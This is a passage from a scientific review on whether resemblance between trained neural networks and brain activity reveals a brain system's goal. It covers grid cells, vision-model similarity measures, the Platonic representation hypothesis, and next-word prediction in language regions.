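Cueva and Wei (2018) and Banino and colleagues (2018) reported that networks trained on path integration developed units resembling grid cells. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, note that Cueva and Wei's lattices were often square rather than hexagonal, and that the units of Banino and colleagues may have been no more grid-like than smoothed random noise. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019), in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, gave a mathematical account of why such networks would form hexagonal patterns. Together these results suggested that path integration explains grid cells, and so that grid cells are a sign of path integration.

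In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete tested how reliably training networks to track position produces grid cells. They trained more than 11,000 networks to report a simulated animal's position from its velocity as it moved around a square arena 2.2 metres wide. The networks differed in architecture, learning method, form of output and other respects. A network counted as tracking position if its average error was below 10 centimetres, and as possibly having grid cells if even one hidden unit passed a threshold on a standard score for hexagonal firing. Most networks learned to track position, but few passed this lenient test for grid cells. The researchers had concentrated their search around settings that had worked in earlier papers, which should have made grid cells more common.

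Whether the networks developed grid cells depended on the form of their output. Grid cells did not appear in networks that reported their position as coordinates, or in networks whose output units each responded most strongly at one place and smoothly less with distance. They appeared only when each output unit also had a ring of inhibition around its preferred place, and then only with particular settings. Earlier papers called these output units place cells, after neurons in the hippocampus that fire at particular places, but Schaeffer and colleagues object that real place cells have no inhibitory ring.

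#### Why the output matters

The mathematics shows how an output can introduce a lattice. One version of the bump with a ring, called a difference of Gaussians, subtracts a wide bump from a narrow one. At distance r from its centre, the unit's activity is

f(r) = α_E exp(−r² / 2σ_E²) − α_I exp(−r² / 2σ_I²)

where α_E and σ_E are the height and width of the narrow bump, and α_I and σ_I are those of the wide one. Any such shape is a sum of waves of different wavelengths. Suppose the wide bump is twice as wide and a quarter as high. The two bumps then have equal volume in two dimensions, so the longest waves cancel. Very short waves are weak in both. The strongest waves lie in between, at a wavelength of about 6.5 times σ_E.

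Hidden units that vary at this wavelength are the most useful for producing the outputs. If their firing rates cannot go below zero, the best arrangement combines waves in three directions, 60 degrees apart, which add up to a hexagonal lattice. A single smooth bump has no peak at an intermediate wavelength, because its longest waves are the strongest.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that the spacing of the grids did depend on the width the programmer chose for the output units. They also found that several earlier papers described two bumps of equal height, while the code used a different function. When they trained networks on the function the papers described, no grids appeared. This follows from the formula, because with equal heights the wide bump has much more volume than the narrow one, so the longest waves dominate again.

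Even settings that should have worked by this reasoning mostly failed. In a dense search of the range where the theory predicted lattices, only one of 1,086 runs scored better on hexagonal firing than the networks built on the earlier code. Two other runs with the same settings but different random seeds did not match it. Almost every network that formed grids had only one module, whereas animals have several, with spacings that grow by a factor of roughly 1.4 from one module to the next.

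#### The reply and what survives it

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues replied within months in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022). They developed their position in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023), which maintains that networks trained on path integration with nonnegative firing rates do develop hexagonal grid cells, and uses the theory of pattern formation to explain when and why. It also reports that trained networks fit neural recordings significantly better than hand-designed models. If the theory correctly identifies the conditions, the many networks without grid cells don't count against it, because most of them did not meet those conditions.

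Schaeffer and colleagues were not persuaded, and in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023) they repeated their claim that path-integrating networks almost never learn grid cells unless researchers insert them by other means. They concluded in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023) that the brain's grid cells probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

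Dorrell and Whittington think the need for precise settings doesn't refute the theory, since the brain could use those settings. They seem right, because the proportion of the 11,000 networks that form grids depends on which networks the researchers chose to train, and nobody knows how likely evolution was to arrive at each design. The output units are a more serious problem, because the theory needs the inhibitory ring, or something else that favours one wavelength, but recordings from the hippocampus fit a plain bump better.

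Hexagonal firing can also appear in models that don't track movement at all, which further complicates the original inference. Dordek and colleagues had obtained it by looking for the best nonnegative summary of difference-of-Gaussian place cells, without using velocity or updating a position estimate. A rival goal, representing position efficiently, is therefore enough to produce the hexagons if the outputs have the right shape. Dorrell and Whittington's review sorts the models by what their designers required of them.

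| What the model has to do | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Represent position efficiently, in several natural versions of the problem | Place cells, no lattice |
| Represent position, with a requirement that favours one wavelength | Hexagonal lattices, but with differing orientations |
| The same, plus path integration | One module of lattices with the same orientation |
| Path integration plus a code for position that needs nonlinear decoding, with nonnegative firing and limits on activity | Several modules, each with its own spacing |

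The shared orientation is the feature that depends on path integration. If all the lattices in a module are shifted copies of each other, then when an animal takes a step north, the currently active cell and the step determine which cell should fire next, wherever the animal is. If the lattices had different orientations, the correct next cell would vary from place to place, and the circuit would have to learn each case. If the circuit only has to represent position, the shared orientation is a disadvantage. Two places at the same point in one cell's repeating pattern are at the same point in every other cell's pattern, so the module's combined activity cannot distinguish them.

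Dorrell and Whittington conclude that grid cells do serve path integration, but much of their evidence comes from sources other than trained networks. Circuit models built by hand predicted a second group of cells that respond to both position and direction of movement, with connections shifted along that direction, and recordings match both predictions. Removing a type of receptor from the brain region containing grid cells disrupted those cells, spared other cells that respond to location, and impaired path integration. Researchers may therefore have inferred the right goal from the early networks, even though the argument was weak.

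Trained networks still differ from the brain in how they track position, and comparing only the grid lattices would miss this difference. In some networks that developed aligned grids, units that fired in stripes performed the path integration, and the network could track its position without its grid units. In the circuit models that best match the brain, the grid cells are essential.

### What the comparisons assume

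The grid-cell dispute depended partly on which phenomenon researchers chose to explain. Hexagonal firing looked distinctive because nobody had expected it, but training on a goal that involved no movement could also produce it. The cells' shared orientation is less striking but distinguishes the goals better. One of the pitch experiments had a similar weakness. It used "transposed" tones, which carry the timing of a low note to a part of the ear that normally responds to high ones. People distinguish such tones poorly, and so did all 400 networks, regardless of how well they had learned to estimate pitch. Saddler and colleagues suspect that nearly any system trained on natural sounds would do badly, since such tones hardly ever occur in nature. The match between networks and people on this test is therefore weak evidence about anything more specific.

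Researchers also have to hold everything except the goal fixed, which is difficult because changing the goal usually changes the training data as well. Dobs and colleagues dealt with this by matching the networks' exposure to faces. In *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization*, Guy, Rosemblaum and Yovel (2026) varied how much face experience networks received, and found that the inversion effect and the disadvantage for unfamiliar groups both grew with experience of upright faces from the familiar group. Two networks with the same goal can thus differ in the size of a human-like effect, so a comparison that doesn't match experience could wrongly attribute such a difference to the goal. This problem is worse in large comparisons of existing vision models, because the models differ in many ways at once. The output units in the grid-cell networks were another uncontrolled factor,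 which researchers mistook for part of the task for several years.

Training networks on rival goals can rule out only the rivals that someone has thought to test. A feature may also reflect a combination of goals. People often see faces in clouds and electrical sockets, and Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, proposed that this comes from being optimised to recognise both faces and objects. They trained networks on combinations of four tasks (identifying faces, detecting faces, categorising objects and detecting objects) and compared them with human behaviour and brain recordings. A study that trained each network on only one task could not have tested their proposal. Four tasks allow 15 combinations, and each additional task roughly doubles the number of networks to train.

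## Surveys of many networks: how far similarity tracks the training goal

Researchers can sometimes use the hundreds of trained vision networks that are free to download instead of training a new one for each rival goal. Comparing these networks shows how often different training objectives lead to similar representations, which helps estimate P(S | not G), the chance of high similarity when the goals differ.

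In *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation in brains and machines*, Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024) selected, from 224 vision models, groups whose members differed only in objective, only in architecture or only in training images. They measured how well each model matched fMRI scans of people looking at photographs. When only the objective differed, models trained on pictures alone and models trained to pair pictures with captions matched the brain nearly equally well. Convolutional networks and transformers also did about equally well. Training images had the largest and most consistent effect.

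Many of the 224 models predicted brain activity about equally well even though their representations clearly differed. Conwell and colleagues suspected that the standard methods for linking models to brains are too flexible to detect these differences.

Learning from pictures and learning from captioned pictures are both broad objectives, and narrower ones may leave clearer traces in a network's representations. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* used 23 networks with the same architecture and training images, each trained on a different visual task. Some tasks were semantic, such as naming objects, and others concerned geometry or the two- or three-dimensional layout of a scene. Networks trained on semantic tasks best predicted the responses of single neurons in visual area V4, and the study concluded that V4 is specialised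 for such tasks. This inference from similarity to purpose is careful because each network served as a control for the others, but it identifies a group of tasks rather than a single goal.

Reviews of the evidence don't settle how much the objective matters. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* concludes that training data and objective often matter more than architecture or scale once other factors are controlled. Conwell and colleagues agree about the training data but not about the objective. When networks trained on different objectives score equally, they may also all be failing in the same way. In *Limits to visual representational correspondence between convolutional neural networks and the human brain*, Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021) compared 14 networks with human brain scans and got similar results whatever the architecture or training. None of the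 networks fully captured how higher visual areas represent real objects.

### Strict and flexible measures

Whether a change of training shows up depends partly on how researchers measure similarity. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, a study first posted in 2025, tested seven measures on 35 vision networks. All the networks had learned from ImageNet. Wu and colleagues sorted them into families by architecture and by whether they had learned from labels (supervised) or from the images alone (self-supervised). They then calculated how well each measure separated the families:

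d′ = (μ_within − μ_between) / √(½(σ²_within + σ²_between))

where μ is the average similarity of pairs within or between families and σ is the standard deviation. If pairs within a family average 0.8, pairs from different families average 0.6, and both standard deviations are 0.05, d′ is 4. Doubling the standard deviations would halve it.

| Measure | How it compares two networks | d′ |
|---|---|---|
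| RSA | Compares distances between patterns, with no fitting | 3.95 |
| CKA | Compares similarities between patterns, with no fitting | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | Pairs up individual units | 3.59 |
| Procrustes alignment | Rotates one network's activity to fit the other's | 2.96 |
| Linear regression | Predicts each unit from any weighted sum of the other network's units | 2.09 |
| Canonical correlation analysis, two versions | Finds the weighted sums of both networks that correlate best | 1.55 and 1.02 |

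The more freedom a measure has to transform one network's activity, the worse it separates the families. Wu and colleagues found a similar ranking in brain scans when they tested how well the measures matched the same visual region across people while separating different regions. Encoding models rely on linear regression, so they are among the weaker tools for detecting that two networks were trained differently.

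The strict measures usually separated supervised from self-supervised networks with the same kind of architecture, especially convolutional ones. When Wu and colleagues combined all the measures, self-supervised convolutional networks grouped with self-supervised transformers rather than with supervised convolutional networks. The combined measure had a d′ of 12.42, but some of its gain over the individual measures may come from the method of combining, which strengthens links between networks that are already close neighbours.

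Switching from regression to RSA only partly solves the problem. A strict measure also gives lower scores to networks that share an objective but differ in architecture, and every artificial network differs in architecture from the brain. A strict measure therefore makes high similarity less likely whether or not the goals are the same.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that differences in training matter less as models improve. It argues that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects, with pictures and text as the shadows in this case.

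Their main measure is mutual nearest neighbours. For each item in a collection, they list the ten items that one network represents as most similar to it, make the same list for a second network, and calculate the proportion of items that appear in both lists. A score of 1 means the two lists match for every item.

They first applied it to 78 vision models with various architectures, objectives and training images. Models that did well on a broad set of visual tasks resembled one another, while weak models varied more. They then used Wikipedia images and their captions to compare vision models with language models trained only on text. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its neighbours for the captions matched a vision model's neighbours for the images. Language models that matched vision models more closely also did better at common-sense reasoning and mathematics.

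The objective still made a difference. CLIP, a vision model trained to match images with captions, agreed with language models more than other vision models did, but the agreement fell after further training on image classification. The scores were also low, with a maximum of about 0.16, which means the two lists of ten shared fewer than two items on average. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

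"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three causes of convergence. The first is the number of tasks. Each task rules out some representations, so fewer remain for a model that has to do many tasks. The second is size, because a larger network is more likely to be able to reach the best solution if there is one. The third is a preference for simplicity. Large networks could fit their data in countless complicated ways, but training tends to find simple ones, which leaves fewer possibilities.

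Huh and colleagues also describe mathematically what the shared representation might be. They consider contrastive learning, in which a network learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs that did not. Under certain conditions, the best representation f satisfies

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + c

where the left side is the similarity of the representations of a and b, P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together, and c is a constant. Suppose umbrellas appear in 2 per cent of scenes, rain in 10 per cent, and both in 1 per cent. If they were unrelated, both would appear in 0.2 per cent. The ratio is 5, so the similarity is log 5, or about 1.6, plus the constant. If every event had exactly one picture and one description, these probabilities would be the same for pictures as for text, and both networks would learn the same similarities.

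Real captions leave things out, and some sentences, such as "I believe in the freedom of speech", have no obvious picture. A more important limitation for inferring goals is that the derivation changes the kind of data but keeps the objective contrastive. It gives a reason for vision and language networks to converge, but not for networks trained on different objectives to converge. The case for convergence across objectives rests on the surveys and the three proposed causes.

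### Measuring the convergence again

The usual measurements can make large models look alike when they are not, for two reasons. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that CKA gives a positive score even to unrelated representations, and that this score rises as the networks get wider relative to the number of items compared. Some of the networks in the original comparison had eight times as many dimensions as there were items. Depth can also inflate the score, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. For networks with 24 and 12 layers, that means picking the highest of 288 scores, which may be high by chance.

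Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belonged to their images, then repeating the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. If τ is the score that only 5 per cent of shuffles exceed, the corrected score is

max[(s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0]

where s is the original score. A raw score of 0.50 with a τ of 0.40 becomes 0.17. After this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For mutual nearest neighbours it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which items are close neighbours, but not on the overall arrangement of items or on the distances between them.

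*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes part of that conclusion. It points out that the nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. To separate these two differences, the paper uses a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each network, it joins all the items with links of the shortest possible total length, then counts how many links appear in both networks. This overlap also grew with model size, and across 204 pairs of models it correlated at 0.97 with the nearest-neighbour score.

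You and colleagues then required the shared links to have similar lengths. At one setting, a link whose length differed by 5 per cent between the networks counted for about 61 per cent of its full value. Both the local and the global scores fell to less than two-fifths of their original values, and the trend with model size flattened as the requirement became stricter. Models therefore seem to converge on which things are related, both nearby and across the whole collection, but much less on the distances between them, which CKA and RSA depend on.

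The score also depends on the number of items. Both of these studies used 1,024 image–caption pairs, as Huh and colleagues had. In a collection that small, a picture of a car may have only a few other vehicles as possible neighbours, so its nearest neighbours will be the same in a vision model and a language model. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million. The nearest neighbours in a vision model could then be cars in the same pose, while those in a language model were captions about the same make of car. The score for a typical pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still far above chance, but models with the same representation would have the same neighbours in a collection of any size.

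When Koepke and colleagues instead let the number of neighbours grow with the collection, agreement stayed steady. They conclude that image and text models share broad categories but arrange the items within each category differently. If so, the "local" neighbours in the smaller studies would also reflect coarse agreement. They also found that the improvement with better language models levelled off among recent ones.

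These criticisms mostly concern comparisons between vision and language models. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data still agreed in the larger collection, and these pairs are more relevant to someone comparing the visual cortex with vision models. But vision models do not fully converge either. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2024) compared 64 vision models on 23 sets of images. The models grouped mainly by training objective, with no obvious grouping by architecture or size, although objective and training data overlapped too much to separate their effects fully.

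Ciernik and colleagues also found that the link between models' performance and the similarity of their representations depends on the images. On sets limited to one kind of thing, such as flowers, models that performed well had similar representations, but on ImageNet, which covers many kinds of object, many pairs of accurate models did not. This may be because background and context give models several ways to recognise an object in ImageNet, while there are fewer ways to tell one flower from another. A brain study that uses only one set of images could therefore overestimate or underestimate how much its candidate models have in common.

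### What convergence would mean for the brain's goal

If the strong form of the hypothesis is right, all capable models have similar representations whatever their objective. A close match between a capable model and the brain is then equally likely whether or not they share a goal. A prior probability of 0.2 for a shared goal would stay at 0.2 after the match, so even an excellent model of the brain's representations may provide no evidence of what the brain is for.

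Cao and Yamins's contravariance principle is that hard tasks have few solutions. Anyone who uses it to explain why systems with the same goal should resemble each other faces a dilemma, because Huh and colleagues use it to explain why models with different objectives should too. If few representations are good enough for any demanding visual task, high similarity is likely whether or not the goals match, so it no longer helps identify a goal. If the principle is weak, networks with different goals may differ more, but a network that shares the brain's goal may also differ from the brain.

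The dilemma is less severe for narrow goals. Huh and colleagues expect convergence only among systems that must do many tasks well. They accept that a system that predicts protein structures may share very little with one that keeps a car in its lane. A match with a capable general model could therefore be evidence that a brain region serves many purposes, as Huth has also suggested for language. That would be informative about the region's role, but much less specific than a claim like "this region predicts the next word".

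It is also uncertain whether models are converging on the representations that brains use. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) treats brain activity as another projection of the same reality, alongside images and text, and predicts that whatever makes models more similar to one another should also make them more similar to the brain. The evidence from vision is mixed. According to *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, one line of work found that models that classified images more accurately matched the brain better, though the trend levelled off among the most accurate models. A study that used RSA found that more complex models matched neural activity less well.

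### Easy features or real constraints

Lampinen and colleagues suggest a deflationary reading, in which different models look alike because easy features dominate their activity. Another possibility is that models converge because there are only a few good ways to represent the world. A match between a model and the brain would then show that the brain has found one of them.

*Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) bears on both readings. Chen and Bonner split each network's activity into independent dimensions, then measured how well other networks and brain scans could each predict every dimension. One set of nine networks shared an architecture but were trained on different tasks, including classifying objects, detecting how far a picture had been rotated and solving jigsaw puzzles. Most of the set's 43,132 dimensions were specific to one network and absent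 from the brain. The few that all the networks shared were also the most brain-like. When Chen and Bonner kept only each network's five or ten most universal dimensions, its RSA match with the brain improved slightly on average.

The shared dimensions tend to be those with the most variance, as the deflationary reading predicts. Controlling for variance reduced the correlation between universality and similarity to the brain from 0.68 to 0.32 in the networks trained on different tasks. But the shared dimensions aren't trivial, since in the late layers they grouped pictures of people, animals, food and sports. Untrained networks also shared some dimensions, but these tracked features such as broad changes in brightness and were much less similar to the brain. Training therefore produced most of the resemblance to the brain, even if many different kinds of training could have done so.

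Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an account of what the shared part is. They model a network's representation of an object X as

f(X) = A(Z ⊙ M) + η

Z is a list with a 1 for each attribute the object has and a 0 for each it lacks. M gives the weight the network puts on each attribute, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A assigns each attribute a direction in the network's activity, and η is noise. Only Z is the same for every network. A lemon is yellow and sour whatever the network is for, but a network trained to sort fruit by colour might put more weight on "yellow" than one trained to predict taste.

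If the noise is small and the attributes' directions overlap little, objects that share many attributes will be neighbours in every network, although the distances can differ. This fits the finding that models agree more about relations than about distances. Bangachev and colleagues support the account by extracting sparse features, only a few of which are active for any object. These features often matched better between vision and language models than the raw activity did. Language models also agreed more about common words than rare ones, as expected if noise comes from a lack of examples.

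The account favours the view that convergence reflects real structure in the world, but it separates that structure from the objective. Facts about the world determine Z, while the objective helps to determine M and A. A measure that only records which objects are neighbours could therefore miss most of the objective's contribution. The meaning of the shared features is also disputed. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations can't settle what a representation is about. A pattern that appears for both lemons and yellow tennis balls might represent lemons and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent anything small and yellow, and two networks that share the pattern would match perfectly in either case.

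The two readings of convergence overlap, since Huh and colleagues propose a preference for simple solutions as one of its causes. The difference between animals and food, for example, can be both a real feature of the world and easy to learn. Researchers could separate the readings by reducing networks to their shared dimensions and testing whether they can still do their original tasks. If the networks failed, the shared dimensions would be only the easy part of the solution.

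On either reading, the shared dimensions are not very useful for identifying a goal, because networks with many different objectives have them. Evidence of a particular goal would have to come from dimensions that the brain shares only with networks trained for that goal. Chen and Bonner found very few dimensions that were both strongly brain-like and specific to certain networks. But many others were partly shared among networks and partly brain-like, and the results from V4 suggest that such differences can still favour one group of tasks over another.

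## Language models, brain scans and the claim that the brain predicts the next word

The best-known attempt to infer a brain system's goal from its resemblance to an artificial network concerns language. A set of regions mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes responds selectively to language, whether heard or read. Language models trained on next-word prediction predict activity in these regions better than earlier models did, and some neuroscientists have concluded that the regions' goal is also to predict the next word. This conclusion fits predictive coding, a popular theory in which the brain constantly predicts what it is about to perceive and learns from its errors.

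### A correlation across 43 models

The most influential version of the argument comes from *The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021), which compared 43 models with three sets of brain recordings. The simplest models were static embeddings such as GloVe, which give a word the same list of numbers in every sentence. The rest were contextual, so their representation of a word depends on the words around it. Some of these, such as GPT-2, had learned to predict the next word from the previous ones, while others, such as BERT, had learned to fill in a missing word from the words on both sides.

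| Recordings | What people did | Noise ceiling (correlation) | Score of GPT2-XL, relative to the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira (fMRI) | Read short passages, one sentence at a time | 0.32 | Close to 100% |
| Fedorenko (electrodes on the brain's surface) | Read sentences, one word at a time | 0.17 | Close to 100% |
| Blank (fMRI) | Listened to stories of about five minutes | 0.20 | 32% |

Schrimpf and colleagues fitted an encoding model to each layer of each network and kept the best layer's score. GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, did best overall. They also measured how well each model predicted the next word in Wikipedia articles, using perplexity:

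perplexity = exp[−(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)]

where N is the number of words and p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

Models that were better at predicting the next word, as measured by lower perplexity, had higher encoding performance. The correlation averaged 0.44 across the three sets of recordings, so prediction skill accounted for roughly a fifth of the variance between models. Models with better prediction skill also more closely matched how long people spent reading each word (r = 0.67). Skill at other language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, did not correlate with encoding performance. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as strong evidence that the language system is "optimized for predictive processing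 in the service of meaning extraction".

A trend across many models is better evidence than one good match, and the other language tasks provided some alternatives to compare with prediction. But Schrimpf and colleagues tested these tasks by fitting simple readouts to networks already trained, usually on predicting words. The tasks were therefore not control objectives, since no model had developed its representations by learning to judge grammar, for example. Schrimpf and colleagues called for controlled comparisons of training objectives, but thought retraining many models on many tasks was too expensive. They added that even retraining might not remove the influence of prediction, because engineers had chosen the models' architectures for their success at predicting words.

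### Prediction, generality and German

Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, looked for another explanation of the trend. Five people listened to about five hours of English podcast stories in a scanner. Antonello and Huth then built encoding models from 97 representations, including static embeddings, the layers of several language models, and representations from systems that label parts of speech, pick out names, or translate English into Mandarin or German. They scored the encoding models on a separate story, which each person heard five times.

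They measured how much information about the next word a linear readout could extract from each representation. This correlated with encoding performance at r = 0.847, confirming the earlier trend on new data. Their alternative explanation was that some representations contain information useful for many language tasks, including predicting the next word and predicting brain activity. To test it, they gave each representation a generality score.

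1. A small linear network learns to reproduce the representation from the GloVe embeddings of the words, but has to pass everything through only 20 numbers. The limit stops large representations from winning through size alone.
2. For each of the other representations, a linear decoder learns to reproduce it from those 20 numbers.
3. The decoders for the same target compete in pairs on new sentences. If the decoder from representation A has a smaller error than the decoder from B on 75 per cent of the sentences, A scores 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 against B.
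4. Averaging these results over all targets and opponents gives A's generality.

Generality correlated with encoding performance at 0.864. That is slightly higher than the figure for next-word prediction, though not significantly so.

Antonello and Huth then repeated the calculation with a single target, a middle layer of the English-to-German translation model. Representations that transferred better to this layer also tended to have higher encoding performance, with a correlation of 0.780. A sensible reading is that a representation needs many kinds of linguistic information to predict the brain well, much of which also helps with translation. The reasoning that led from next-word prediction to the brain's goal would instead suggest that the listeners' brains were trying to translate the stories into German, even though none of the five listeners spoke it fluently.

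| What a representation is good at | Correlation with encoding performance |
|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | 0.847 |
| Transferring to other representations in general | 0.864 |
| Transferring to an English-to-German translation model | 0.780 |

These figures do not show that generality is the real cause. The 97 representations came from only 14 models and tagging tasks, so they are far from independent, and a representation's generality depends on which others are in the pool. Antonello and Huth acknowledge that the three measures are too closely correlated to distinguish between rival causes. Their argument relies only on the weaker claim that the trend would probably appear whether or not the brain's goal is prediction. In Bayesian terms, P(S | not G) is high, so the trend barely changes the probability of a shared goal.

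### What the layers show

The layers of a single language model offer a different test, because some predict the next word better than others. In GPT-2, words enter at the first layer, and the representations gradually change until the last layer produces the prediction. If language regions in the brain hold predictions of the next word, the late layers should match their activity best. Antonello and Huth found that the match with brain activity peaked between 60 and 80 per cent of the way through the network and then fell sharply, while next-word prediction kept improving almost to the end.

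An average over the brain could hide a small region that does hold predictions. To look for one, they used variance partitioning on GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers. They fitted one encoding model to layer 9, the best layer, and another to layers 9 and 12 together. The variance that only layer 12 explains is then

unique(12) = R²(9 and 12) − R²(9)

where R² is again the share of variance explained, here in new recordings. Layer 12 explained no significant variance beyond layer 9 in any part of the cortex. The average was slightly negative, because the extra features gave the regression more to fit without adding useful information. Layer 9 did explain some variance that layer 12 could not.

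This result counts against the claim that some region holds next-word predictions in the same form as GPT-2's last layer. It is weaker evidence about what the language system is optimised for. Training on next-word prediction also shaped layer 9 of GPT-2, although it is not the best layer at that task. Someone who recorded only layer 9 and found it poor at predicting words would be wrong to conclude that GPT-2 was trained for something else. A brain could likewise have developed its representations because they help with prediction, yet hold few explicit predictions where a scanner can measure them.

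Antonello and Huth consider this reply and find it plausible that prediction is the objective of the language system, or that the brain predicts concepts rather than words, but they think both versions are too vague to test. They ask what observation would favour prediction over an absurd goal, such as translating into German, if skill at predicting words is irrelevant. They invite supporters of conceptual prediction to state it precisely enough to be tested. They also accept that fMRI may be too coarse in space and time to detect predictions. They say none of their results is evidence against predictive coding, and conclude only that encoding models don't currently support it.

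### Shuffled sentences and simple features

Antonello and Huth accepted that models that predict the next word better also fit the brain better, but disputed why. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), at the University of California, Los Angeles, questioned whether the trend in the original recordings was real. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* reanalysed the three sets of recordings that Schrimpf and colleagues had used, concentrating on the people who read passages.

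The problem was that Schrimpf and colleagues had assigned sentences to the fitting and test sets at random, so sentences from one passage could end up in both. Brain activity recorded close together in time is similar, partly for reasons unrelated to the text, so the response to a passage's second sentence resembles the responses to its first and third. A model can use this similarity to predict responses in the test set without representing language at all.

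To show how much this mattered, Feghhi and colleagues built a feature that contains no information about words. Each sentence has its own unit, which it activates most strongly, and it activates the units of nearby sentences in the same passage more weakly. The second of four sentences might have the pattern (0.6, 1, 0.6, 0.1), with zeros for every other passage. With shuffled data, this feature predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL did. When the researchers kept whole passages together in either the fitting or the test set, the feature predicted nothing, as it should, while GPT2-XL still predicted some brain activity.

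How the data were divided also changed which layers best matched the brain data. With shuffled data, GPT2-XL's early and late layers fitted best. With whole passages held out, the middle layers did. Across layers, the two sets of scores were negatively correlated in both passage experiments (−0.93 and −0.76). Antonello and Huth had tested their encoding models on separate stories, so this problem doesn't affect their results.

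Feghhi and colleagues next asked how much of GPT2-XL's remaining success simple features could explain. They calculated

Ω = [1 − (R²(simple + model) − R²(simple)) / R²(model)] × 100%

If the simple features explain 4 per cent of the variance, the language model explains 5 per cent, and the two together also explain 5 per cent, then Ω is 80 per cent, meaning that the simple features account for four-fifths of what the language model explains.

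| Recordings | Simple features | Ω for GPT2-XL |
|---|---|---|
| Pereira, first experiment | Sentence length, position in the passage, static embeddings | 81% |
| Pereira, second experiment | The same | 90% |
| Fedorenko | Position of the word in the sentence | 82% |
| Blank | None needed, as GPT2-XL did no better than chance | – |

The same approach explained why untrained models can predict brain responses. Schrimpf and colleagues had found that GPT2-XL with random weights still reached about half of the noise ceiling, and suggested that its architecture might already be brain-like. In the passage experiments, sentence length and position accounted for at least 98 per cent of what the untrained network explained. A random network can encode sentence length because its first layer gives every word's activity a positive average, so the total over a sentence grows with the number of words.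 It can also encode position, because GPT-2 adds a fixed pattern for each position in the text.

Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, then retested the main trend using 36 of the original models and the perplexity scores that Schrimpf and colleagues had published. They kept passages, sentences or stories whole and used the best method of extracting activity from each model. With this setup, skill at next-word prediction correlated with encoding performance only if they included the two static embeddings. Among the 34 contextual models, the correlation was not significant in any of the three sets of recordings. The trend therefore mostly reflected a difference between models that use context and models that do not.

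Models trained to predict the next word also didn't consistently fit better than models trained to fill in missing words. They had seemed better with the passages partly because researchers often used only the activity at the end of each sentence, which puts models that read in both directions at a disadvantage. This matters for the argument about goals because filling in a missing word is a closely related but rival objective, one that doesn't require anticipation because the reader can see both sides of the gap.

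The simple features may still be relevant to language. In the Fedorenko recordings, activity at many electrodes rises over the course of a sentence as the reader builds up its meaning, so a word's position may stand in for linguistic processing. The reanalysis shows that these recordings cannot distinguish between the explanations, so it does not establish that the brain only counts words. The recordings are also small, and Feghhi and colleagues say that the gap between simple and complex features might be much larger with more data from each person.

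Hadidi and colleagues limit their conclusions in the same way. Of 28 studies they reviewed that used other recordings, only one had shuffled the data. Other results on the link between next-word prediction and brain fit are mixed but lean positive, particularly in studies with longer, more natural stories. The survey *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment* (2023) also describes a positive relationship but notes that skill at prediction is an imperfect guide to brain fit. The correlation may well be real in larger datasets. If so, Antonello and Huth's question about its cause remains open.

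### Larger models and longer training

Language models have grown much larger since 2021, so researchers can now study a much wider range of predictive skill. In *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded from electrodes on the brains of people with epilepsy while they listened to a 30-minute podcast. They compared models with between 82 million and 70 billion parameters. Encoding performance rose by a roughly equal amount with each tenfold increase in parameters, up to a plateau at about 7 billion. The gain also appeared within one family of models trained on the same text.

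We would expect this trend under both the prediction account and the generality account. Larger models predict words better, so the trend could reflect a goal they share with the brain. But size improves many abilities at once, and a larger model probably also represents more of a sentence's grammar and meaning.

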